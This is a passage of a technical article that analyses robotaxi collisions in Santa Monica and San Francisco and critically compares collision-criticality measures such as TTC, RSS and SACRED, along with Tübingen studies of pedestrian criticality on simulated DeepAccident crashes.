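Waymo claims that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The figure comes from the company's own peer-reviewed model, which Waymo did not name in its statement. Its established model at the time was NIEON (non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict). NIEON simulates a driver who never looks away, which is a demanding standard in one respect, but the simulated driver starts with the speed and position that the automated vehicle had when the danger appeared.

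If Waymo used NIEON here, the comparison covers only the last second. Assuming equally hard braking, hitting her at 14 mph rather than 6 mph means braking over 2 m less road, so the simulated human began to brake about a quarter of a second later than the taxi, which is a plausible advantage for a computer. But a human with those slower reactions who had been passing the queue at 13 mph would have stopped in time, and one who was driving at 12 mph and never braked would still have hit her at a lower speed than the simulated driver did. NHTSA is asking whether a careful driver would have gone that slowly past a school, and a model that starts at the taxi's speed cannot be used to answer that.

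In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with the Delft University of Technology. It simulates how a driver's beliefs about a situation change and which evasive manoeuvre the driver makes as a result. It can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. The model might therefore help analyse the Santa Monica collision, but the announcement does not apply it to that case.

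### San Francisco, October 2023

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the San Francisco collision from the car's recordings. Cruise (2024) published the analysis, with many passages blacked out, in a filing with the state regulator. The table follows Exponent's timeline. The speeds in the first two rows come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* by Philip Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who took them from Exponent's graphs.

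At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right lane. Both set off when the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman started to cross from the right against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Time before the Cruise car hit her | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s | she steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
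| 5.3 s | she leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 s | she stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| 2.9 s | the Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| 1.17 s | she comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| 0.78 s | she lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 s | the software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | the Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |

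The software had tracked her correctly for half a minute before the Nissan hit her. The track became intermittent while she was on the Nissan's bonnet and roof. The robotaxi finally braked for an unidentified object in front of it.

### Danger through a third road user

TTC is defined for a pair of road users. The three pairs in this scene had the following TTC values when the woman stopped in the Nissan's lane.

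| Pair | Situation | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car and pedestrian | she is standing in the next lane | infinite |
| Cruise car and Nissan | they are driving side by side | infinite |
| Nissan and pedestrian | she is standing in its path | about 2 s |

Only the Nissan and the woman were in danger of colliding. Exponent found that the Cruise car's software had predicted paths for both, and that from 4.8 s before the second impact these paths were consistent with a collision between them. The software compared each path with the car's own plan and correctly found no conflict, but it did not consider that the Nissan and the woman might collide, or where she would go if they did.

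A developer could close this gap by computing TTC for the other pairs as well. This takes little compute but would raise many false alarms. With 20 road users around the car, 20 pairs include the ego vehicle and 190 don't, and in city traffic many of those 190 briefly have a short TTC until somebody brakes. The latest braking point is a better trigger than a fixed threshold. At 21.7 mph, the Nissan had to start braking at 8 m/s² at least 0.6 s before impact to avoid the pedestrian. If it had not begun to slow by then, a collision was nearly certain, and the Cruise car still had 3.5 s.

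The software would also need a different forecast for the woman after the first impact. In the 2.1 s between the Nissan hitting her and her landing in the next lane, she travelled roughly 20 m along the road. A reachable set for a pedestrian who can move at 2.8 m/s grows by only 6 m in that time, so it would have stayed near the crosswalk while the Nissan carried her away. Once a car has hit someone, the forecast has to assume that the person moves at the car's speed and may come off on either side.

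A cyclist was hurt in a similar way in Miami Beach in July 2026. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a car making a U-turn hit the cyclist and propelled the bicycle into the front of a Waymo taxi. The taxi had already stopped because the car had pulled out into the road, so it did not add a second impact at speed. Nothing in the report suggests that the taxi's software had foreseen the first impact. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries.

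### Whether Cruise's car should have slowed earlier

Koopman's criticism begins with what the Cruise car did well before the Nissan hit the woman. The car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane when it arrived. But California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take whatever other action the pedestrian's safety requires, and Koopman argues that accelerating because of a confident forecast uses up the time needed to respond to surprises. The woman might, for example, have noticed the Nissan and run back.

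Based on Exponent's figures, if the car had held 15 mph from the moment she stopped in the Nissan's lane instead of accelerating, it would have reached the point of impact an estimated 0.7 s later than it did. It would then have had about 1.5 s after she landed, instead of 0.78 s, and could have stopped even with the half-second its software took to respond.

Koopman also argues that the car should have reacted to the first collision. In his view, there were three signs of high risk, as the pedestrian was trapped by traffic in the next lane, a car was driving at her, and it then visibly hit her. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 m from the point where it later hit her too. If it had begun to brake half a second after that first impact, a steady deceleration of 1.6 m/s² would have stopped it in time, which is gentler than most braking for a red light.

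Cruise's staff took the opposing view that it was unreasonable to expect the Nissan to speed up and hit the woman, and her to then land in their car's lane. Koopman quotes them calling the idea of tracking her through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and some might not have seen the first impact because of glare or the car's windscreen pillar.

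Exponent is mostly right about the human driver. It calculates that the Cruise car had to start braking at least 0.78 s before contact, including the delay in its brakes. That leaves 2.1 s after the Nissan's impact, so only the quickest drivers in the assumed range would have braked in time. But Exponent also writes that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted to the first impact. This is hard to reconcile with its 0.78 s figure, since 2.1 s is a long time for a computer that was already tracking both parties.

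Koopman's claim that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by responding to her presence in its lane is also too optimistic. She landed there 0.78 s before contact, just as the car had to start braking to avoid her, so the software would have had no time to recognise her. The car needed to track her through the air, which would have given it another 0.4 s, or to react to the first collision.

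The exact sequence was unforeseeable, but a collision next to the car could send a person or a vehicle in any direction, and that was reason enough to slow down. Such collisions are rare, so braking gently for every one of them would cause very few false alarms. Slowing for everyone who has just left the car's lane would cause more unnecessary braking, though holding the speed until they reach the kerb would cause little delay. Exponent itself lists the failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

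### A wrong position after the impact

The case became notorious mostly for what happened after the Cruise car hit the woman. The car's software was designed to choose a response based on what the car had hit and where. It would make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a person, but pull over to the edge of the road after a less severe collision, such as a side impact.

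The software used the object's most recent track to locate the impact. By then the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent toward the next lane. The track did not match her real position, and the software placed the impact on the car's side.

The only error was in the pedestrian's position. Her classification did not matter, because Cruise's software responded the same way to every object that was not a vehicle, identified or not. In Tempe, by contrast, reclassification erased the track. A TTC computed from a position beside the car would have been infinite for a car moving straight ahead, even though she was underneath it.

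The car stopped 1.78 s after the impact and set off again 0.05 s later. It was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre should have ended, but the software rejected the spot because the edge of that lane was labelled wrongly on the map. The car dragged the woman for about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible in a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car stopped because her body caused a mismatch between its wheel speeds, which the software misinterpreted as a vehicle fault.

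Exponent acknowledges that a human driver who felt the impact would not have driven on without looking. Koopman recommends that an automated car stay still after a collision until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath. In San Francisco, the car had tracked a person for half a minute, then lost track of her right beside it just before it hit something. Waiting for a human to check would also have worked, because staff at Cruise's remote centre had video and sound from the car within five seconds, though by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. However, a stationary robotaxi blocks traffic, and Koopman suspects that complaints about stranded cars had encouraged Cruise to make them move off quickly.

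Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month after the collision, covers only this last part. Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles, and the report states that with the update the car would have remained stationary. The report does not mention reacting to a collision in the next lane. It also states that the car "braked aggressively" before contact, but Exponent's figures show that it slowed by only 0.5 mph.

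The filing calls the event a "singular incident" but estimates that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in about three years.

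## Measures compared on simulated accidents

The two robotaxi collisions show how an estimate can fail, but not how often. Researchers at the University of Tübingen compared measures on many collisions using the simulated DeepAccident data. In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) tested existing measures on crashes between vehicles. Gamerdinger and colleagues (2026) added pedestrians to the comparison, along with a new measure designed for them and a classifier that learns criticality from examples.

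### The simulated crashes

*DeepAccident* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulates crashes in CARLA, a driving simulator, using US government reports on how real crashes begin. Its 12 crash types all involve two vehicles at an intersection. In one type, a car runs a red light into cross traffic, and in another, a car turns left in front of an oncoming car. Wang and colleagues calculated where the two vehicles' planned paths cross and chose starting positions from which both would arrive there at about the same time. Two more vehicles follow the first two, and all four record the scene ten times a second for at most ten seconds.

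Pedestrians are background traffic in these scenes, so the data contain no systematic set of pedestrian crashes. They do include some scenes with unplanned collisions between vehicles and crossing pedestrians, which Wang and colleagues kept.

Both Tübingen studies gave the measures the simulator's exact values. Wang and colleagues tested a harder task, training a network to predict collisions from one car's camera images. They scored it from 0 to 100 on whether it foresaw the crash and placed the colliding road users roughly correctly. The network scored 74.7 one second before the collision and 28.7 two seconds before.

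### Five alternatives to TTC

**Modified TTC** takes present accelerations into account. It is the smallest positive time t that solves

gap = Δv·t + ½·Δa·t²

where Δv is the closing speed and Δa the closing acceleration. A car at 10 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches a person standing 30 m ahead in 2.4 s instead of 3.0 s. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it stops after 25 m and the modified TTC is infinite. (The 2025 paper prints the solution with a speed added to a squared speed, probably a misprint.)

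**Time-to-accident**, the Swedish researchers' measure, is the TTC when evasive action begins, so each encounter has a single value. The 2025 study instead calculates a value for every frame, using a formula that includes the ego vehicle's speed and the mean speed but no distance. For two cars both driving at 10 m/s, the result is below the study's 1.5 s threshold whether they are 5 m or 500 m apart.

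**The criticality index** is v²/TTC, where v is the ego vehicle's speed. It gives more weight to fast cars because they do more harm. With the usual threshold of 100, it flags a road user at a TTC of 4 s if the car is driving at 20 m/s, 1 s at 10 m/s and 0.25 s at 5 m/s. But a car at 5 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking at a TTC of at least 0.31 s to stop in time. With this braking, the index flags pedestrians too late for the car to stop at any speed below 22.5 km/h.

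**Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)** is a mathematical model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. It prescribes a minimum gap lengthwise and another sideways, and a situation is dangerous when both gaps are too small. For a car behind another road user, the lengthwise gap is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time and b its guaranteed braking deceleration. The road user ahead moves at speed w and has a maximum braking deceleration of c. With invented but reasonable values (ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s²), a car at 10 m/s must keep 17 m from a person standing in its lane.

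Mori, Storms and Peters (2023) define **SACRED**, a set of four distances for motorways, in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*. Their distance for a vehicle ahead has the same form as the RSS gap but uses worst-case values. It assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates at 10 m/s² during a reaction time of 1.5 s, then brakes at 7 m/s². The car at 10 m/s would reach 25 m/s before braking, so the required distance to a stationary person grows from 17 m to 71 m. Mori and colleagues chose these assumptions so that a test of a car's perception would overlook no relevant object, and they accept the resulting false alarms.

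### Results for crashes between vehicles

The 2025 study covers 159 crashes with 4,995 frames. For each frame, Gamerdinger and colleagues checked whether a measure flagged the vehicle that would later collide with the ego vehicle. The table gives the share of crashes with at least one such flag, the share of frames flagged, and the average time from the first flag to the collision. It also includes stopping distance with a 10% margin, which depends only on the ego vehicle.

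| Measure | Threshold | Crashes flagged at least once | Frames flagged | First flag before collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 4 s | 0.977 | 0.346 | 2.6 s |
| Modified TTC | 4 s | 0.977 | 0.219 | 3.8 s |
| Criticality index | 100 | 0.977 | 0.127 | 0.7 s |
| RSS | 1 m sideways margin | 0.895 | 0.188 | 1.7 s |
| Stopping distance | none | 0.953 | 0.583 | 4.0 s |
| Time-to-accident | 1.5 s | 1.000 | 0.976 | 5.7 s |
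| SACRED | none | 1.000 | 0.979 | 5.7 s |

The number of crashes is probably 86 rather than 159. A combination of time-to-accident and SACRED flagged the other vehicle in every frame, on average from 5.7 s before the collision, so the recordings last 5.7 s on average. At ten frames a second, 4,995 frames make about 86 such recordings. The shares in the table also all match whole numbers out of 86 (0.977 is 84 of 86), but no whole number out of 159 gives 0.977.

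The length of the recordings also helps explain TTC's low score. Even a perfect forecast with a threshold of 1 s would flag the other vehicle only in the last second of each recording, or about 18% of the frames.

| TTC threshold | Frames flagged | Approximate share for a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.171 | 0.18 |
| 2 s | 0.268 | 0.35 |
| 3 s | 0.321 | 0.53 |
| 4 s | 0.346 | 0.70 |

TTC performs almost as well as a perfect forecast one second before a crash and about half as well at four seconds. This decline would be expected because TTC assumes constant velocity, while vehicles at an intersection brake and turn. The formulas may also contribute. The paper gives formulas for a stationary object, two vehicles driving in the same direction and two vehicles meeting head-on, but none for paths that cross at an angle. The two-dimensional form of TTC might therefore have done better.

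### Why flagging everything scores well

Time-to-accident and SACRED score almost 1 because the study checks only the vehicle that crashed, so false alarms about other vehicles do not lower their scores. A rule that calls every road user critical at all times would get 1.000 for crashes, 1.000 for frames and 5.7 s of warning, the best possible result in every column. The formula for time-to-accident contains no distance, so at city speeds it comes close to calling every road user critical at all times.

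The same flaw affects the study's two proposed improvements. One flags a vehicle if either of two measures does, so adding a measure can only raise the score. Adding RSS to TTC raised the share of frames from 0.346 to 0.418, and adding SACRED raised it to 0.979. The other improvement applies a measure from both vehicles' points of view. This doubled the share for RSS, from 0.188 to 0.375, because the gap between two vehicles can be shorter than one's safe distance but not the other's. Neither result measures how many harmless vehicles the change would also flag.

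Gamerdinger and colleagues concluded that time-to-accident, SACRED, RSS and stopping distance were the most suitable measures. A year later, in their 2026 study, they dropped time-to-accident and SACRED, writing that the two had flagged nearly 100% of objects, "which cannot be considered as reliable".

### A safety score for perception

The Tübingen group uses a criticality measure to grade detectors by how dangerous their misses are. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score based on RSS, with a reference to the Tempe crash. The method predicts positions over slightly more than the time the car needs to stop. A miss counts as safety-critical if the object comes closer than the RSS distance during that time.

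For vehicles, EPSM, the 2025 successor, replaces RSS with TTC and the closest encounter. For pedestrians, Gamerdinger and colleagues use only the circle described earlier. Its radius is the distance a pedestrian walks in four seconds (5 to 6 m at a normal pace), and any pedestrian inside it is rated fully critical.

The circle works for a slow car near many pedestrians, but it has two serious gaps. Its radius is zero for a woman standing still in the lane, so she is never inside it. The radius also does not grow with the car's speed. For a woman walking at 1.4 m/s, it is 5.6 m, the distance a car braking at 8 m/s² needs to stop from 34 km/h. Above that speed, she enters the circle only when the car can no longer stop for her. The paper gives no criticality for pedestrians outside the circle. If that criticality is zero, the score does not penalise a detector for missing her while the car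 can still stop.

EPSM multiplies criticality by severity, which it takes from a statistical model of real pedestrian crashes. The probability that a pedestrian of age A dies or suffers a serious injury at impact speed V is

P = e^z/(1 + e^z), with z = −2.9893 + 0.0013·V² + 0.0286·A

The paper gives no unit for V, but the numbers make sense only in km/h. For a 40-year-old, P is 0.80 at 50 km/h and 0.34 at 30 km/h. Gamerdinger and colleagues treat any probability below 0.5 as no harm, so they count every impact below 38 km/h as harmless for a 40-year-old and every impact below 46 km/h as harmless for a nine-year-old. This is hard to defend when, at 30 km/h, about one in three 40-year-olds would die or be seriously injured.

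The score weights the worst miss 16 times and the second worst four times as heavily as any other. If a detector misses a 40-year-old directly in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h, and she is the only critical object, her severity is about 0.27 and the object score is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. On the paper's five-step scale for the final score, 0.73 is "good".

The published test doesn't reveal these problems because it uses crashes between vehicles. In the paper's main example, a simulated detector misses a car coming from the left. As the car approaches, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the detector's ordinary score stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Weighting misses by danger can therefore reveal failures that a plain count doesn't. The paper reports no separate results for pedestrians.

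### The 2026 measure for pedestrians

The new measure closes both gaps. It calculates the area a pedestrian could reach within the forecast horizon, assuming she could walk at 2.8 m/s whatever her present speed. This area is a circle shifted slightly forward, because turning round takes time. The measure also calculates an area for the ego vehicle, limited by how sharply the vehicle can steer. If the two areas overlap, the pedestrian is classed as critical. The idea comes from the space occupancy index, which Westhofen and colleagues describe as giving each road user a personal space and counting how often others enter it.

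Two further rules cover people close to the car. Any pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the braking distance is critical. For a car braking from 10 m/s at 8 m/s², that means within 12.5 m. The zone is at least 6 m long, so that a person crossing in front of a waiting car also counts.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the measures on 480 DeepAccident scenes, treating each of the four recording vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle. This gave 161,744 frames with almost 5.5 million labelled objects. The next table gives the results for pedestrians. For easier comparison, its last two columns restate them for a group of 1,000 pedestrians, 90 of whom are critical.

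| Measure | Precision | Recall | Flagged of 1,000 | Critical ones found of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.993 | 0.029 | 3 | 3 |
| Criticality index | 0.137 | 0.055 | 36 | 5 |
| Modified TTC | 0.092 | 0.286 | 279 | 26 |
| RSS | 0.614 | 0.282 | 41 | 25 |
| SACRED | 0.090 | 0.802 | 806 | 72 |
| Time-to-accident | 0.090 | 0.973 | 977 | 88 |
| New measure | 0.959 | 0.449 | 42 | 40 |

The figure of 90 follows from the results for time-to-accident, which flags nearly everyone with a precision of 0.09. A measure that flags everyone has a precision equal to the share of pedestrians who are critical, so that share is about 9%. SACRED and modified TTC have about the same precision, so a pedestrian they flag is about as likely to be critical as one picked at random. The 2025 study could not have detected that these measures do no better than chance.

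The new measure flags about as many pedestrians as RSS does, and nearly all of those it flags are critical. But it misses more than half of the critical pedestrians, which is a lot for a measure meant to identify everyone a detector must not miss.

The paper combines precision P and recall R into one number, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). It reports an F1 of 0.57 for the new measure, but the printed precision and recall give 0.61. The paper does not explain the difference. If 0.57 is an error, it understates the new measure's performance. The improvement over RSS, whose F1 is 0.39, is 47% with the printed value and 58% with the recalculated one. Flagging every pedestrian would give an F1 of 0.16, which is higher than TTC's 0.06.

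### How the labels favour the new measure

The results depend on which pedestrians the researchers labelled critical, and the paper does not state which of its two sets of labels the tables use. One set requires three measures to agree that a pedestrian is critical: RSS, TTC below 3 s and the criticality index. With those labels, each of the three measures would have a recall of 1 at the same thresholds, but their recall in the table is between 0.03 and 0.28. The tables must therefore use, at least mostly, the other set, which is based on reachability.

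Under that rule, a pedestrian is critical if the area she could reach touches the path that the ego vehicle went on to drive. Her area is a circle whose radius is her current speed multiplied by the time horizon. The new measure similarly checks whether a near-circular area around her meets the car's area. The label and the measure assume different speeds and treat the car differently, but both define danger as an overlap between the pedestrian's area and the car's.

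The women from the earlier crossing example illustrate the points below. The car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s, and each woman is 30 m ahead and 4 m to the side of its centre line. The horizon is 4 s throughout, chosen for illustration.

| Pedestrian | Critical by the label | TTC below 4 s | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| stands still | no | no | yes |
| walks toward the lane at 1.5 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
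| walks toward the lane at 2.0 m/s | yes | no | yes |
| walks away from the lane at 1.5 m/s | yes | no | yes |

TTC flags only the woman the car would hit, so by these labels it has perfect precision but a recall of one third. The new measure finds all three critical women and raises one false alarm. If the label were "would be hit if nothing changed", TTC would have perfect precision and recall, and the new measure would have a precision of one quarter.

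The label also oddly marks a woman walking away from the road as critical but not one standing at the kerb, because the standing woman's circle has a radius of zero. It ignores timing too, so a spot that the car left seconds earlier still counts. TTC's recall of 0.03 thus mostly reflects that very few of the pedestrians who could reach the car's path were on a collision course. The low recall is a limitation if the aim is to list everyone a detector must not miss, but it is weak evidence of how well TTC predicts collisions.

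The new measure finds everyone in this example, but its recall is much lower in the real test. The label may cover a longer time horizon than the measure, but the paper doesn't give either horizon.

### The trained classifier

Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained statistical models to reproduce the labels for all classes of road users. The inputs for each object are its class, relative position, size, heading, relative velocity, number of lidar points and whether it is visible to a camera. The best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

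| Method, all road users | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.994 | 0.082 | 0.143 |
| RSS | 0.699 | 0.238 | 0.355 |
| Logistic regression | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.684 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.916 |
| Random forest | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.936 |

The abstract reports an F1 of 0.96 and an improvement of 275% over existing measures, but the table supports neither figure. The highest F1 in the table is 0.936, which is 2.64 times the RSS value of 0.355, an improvement of 164%. The 275% is probably a ratio that the paper presents as an increase, since 0.96 is about 2.7 times 0.355.

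The split between training and test data raises a larger doubt. The paper describes a "layered 80/20 train-test split", which presumably means that both parts contain the same proportion of critical objects, but it does not mention keeping whole scenes together. At ten frames a second, a walking pedestrian moves about 14 cm between frames, so neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the researchers assigned frames at random, 96% of the test frames from the middle of a recording have a direct neighbour in the training data. A random forest can then do well on the test frames because it was trained on near copies of them.

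Two details fit the suspicion that the tree-based models memorised scenes. First, the label depends on where the ego vehicle drove afterwards, but the models receive neither its planned path nor its speed. A car about to turn right and one about to go straight can therefore produce the same input but have different correct labels. Second, logistic regression, which is too simple to memorise scenes, scored far lower than the tree-based models, although they may also have scored higher because they can capture more complex relationships in the data. Only a test on unseen scenes can settle this, and it would have to hold out all four vehicles' recordings of each scene together. DeepAccident has its own split by scene, but the study used only the training part because the other parts lack data files it needed.

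The researchers also tuned each model's decision threshold on the test data, trying values from 0.01 to 0.99 and keeping the one with the highest F1. This probably inflates the reported scores only slightly, far less than neighbouring frames could, because the test set has about a million objects and they chose only one number per model.

The classifier's F1 of 0.936 covers all road users. The paper calls the classifier "well suited for pedestrian criticality classification" but gives no separate figure for pedestrians and does not compare the classifier with the new pedestrian measure.

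### No agreed ground truth

Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that criticality has no standard labels because it has no standard definition. Westhofen and colleagues found the term ambiguous in both research and industry, and Mori and colleagues found no consensus on which measure or threshold to use.

Westhofen and colleagues define a valid measure as one that is close to the actual probability and severity of an accident. The Tübingen studies used three substitutes, none of which provides either number: collisions, agreement among existing measures, and reachability. Collisions are the least disputable, but they mark at most one or two road users in a scene as critical and leave out a pedestrian who clears the car's path 0.35 s before it arrives. Agreement among existing measures includes only people whom all the measures flag, so it cannot reveal anyone they all miss. Reachability covers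 near misses, but the number of critical pedestrians then depends on the assumed speed and horizon. Each substitute would rank the measures differently.

Mori and colleagues outline a test that needs no labels. A network trained on human driving predicts what happens next in a recorded scene, first from all the road users around the car and then only from those that a measure classifies as relevant. If the second prediction is worse, the measure has left out a relevant road user. If removing some of the relevant road users as well does not make the prediction worse, the measure may be flagging too many. The test would not show when a measure wrongly leaves out certain pedestrians. Drivers often pass a person waiting at the kerb without slowing down or moving over, so removing her would hardly change the prediction, even though a car that has not detected her cannot respond if she steps out.
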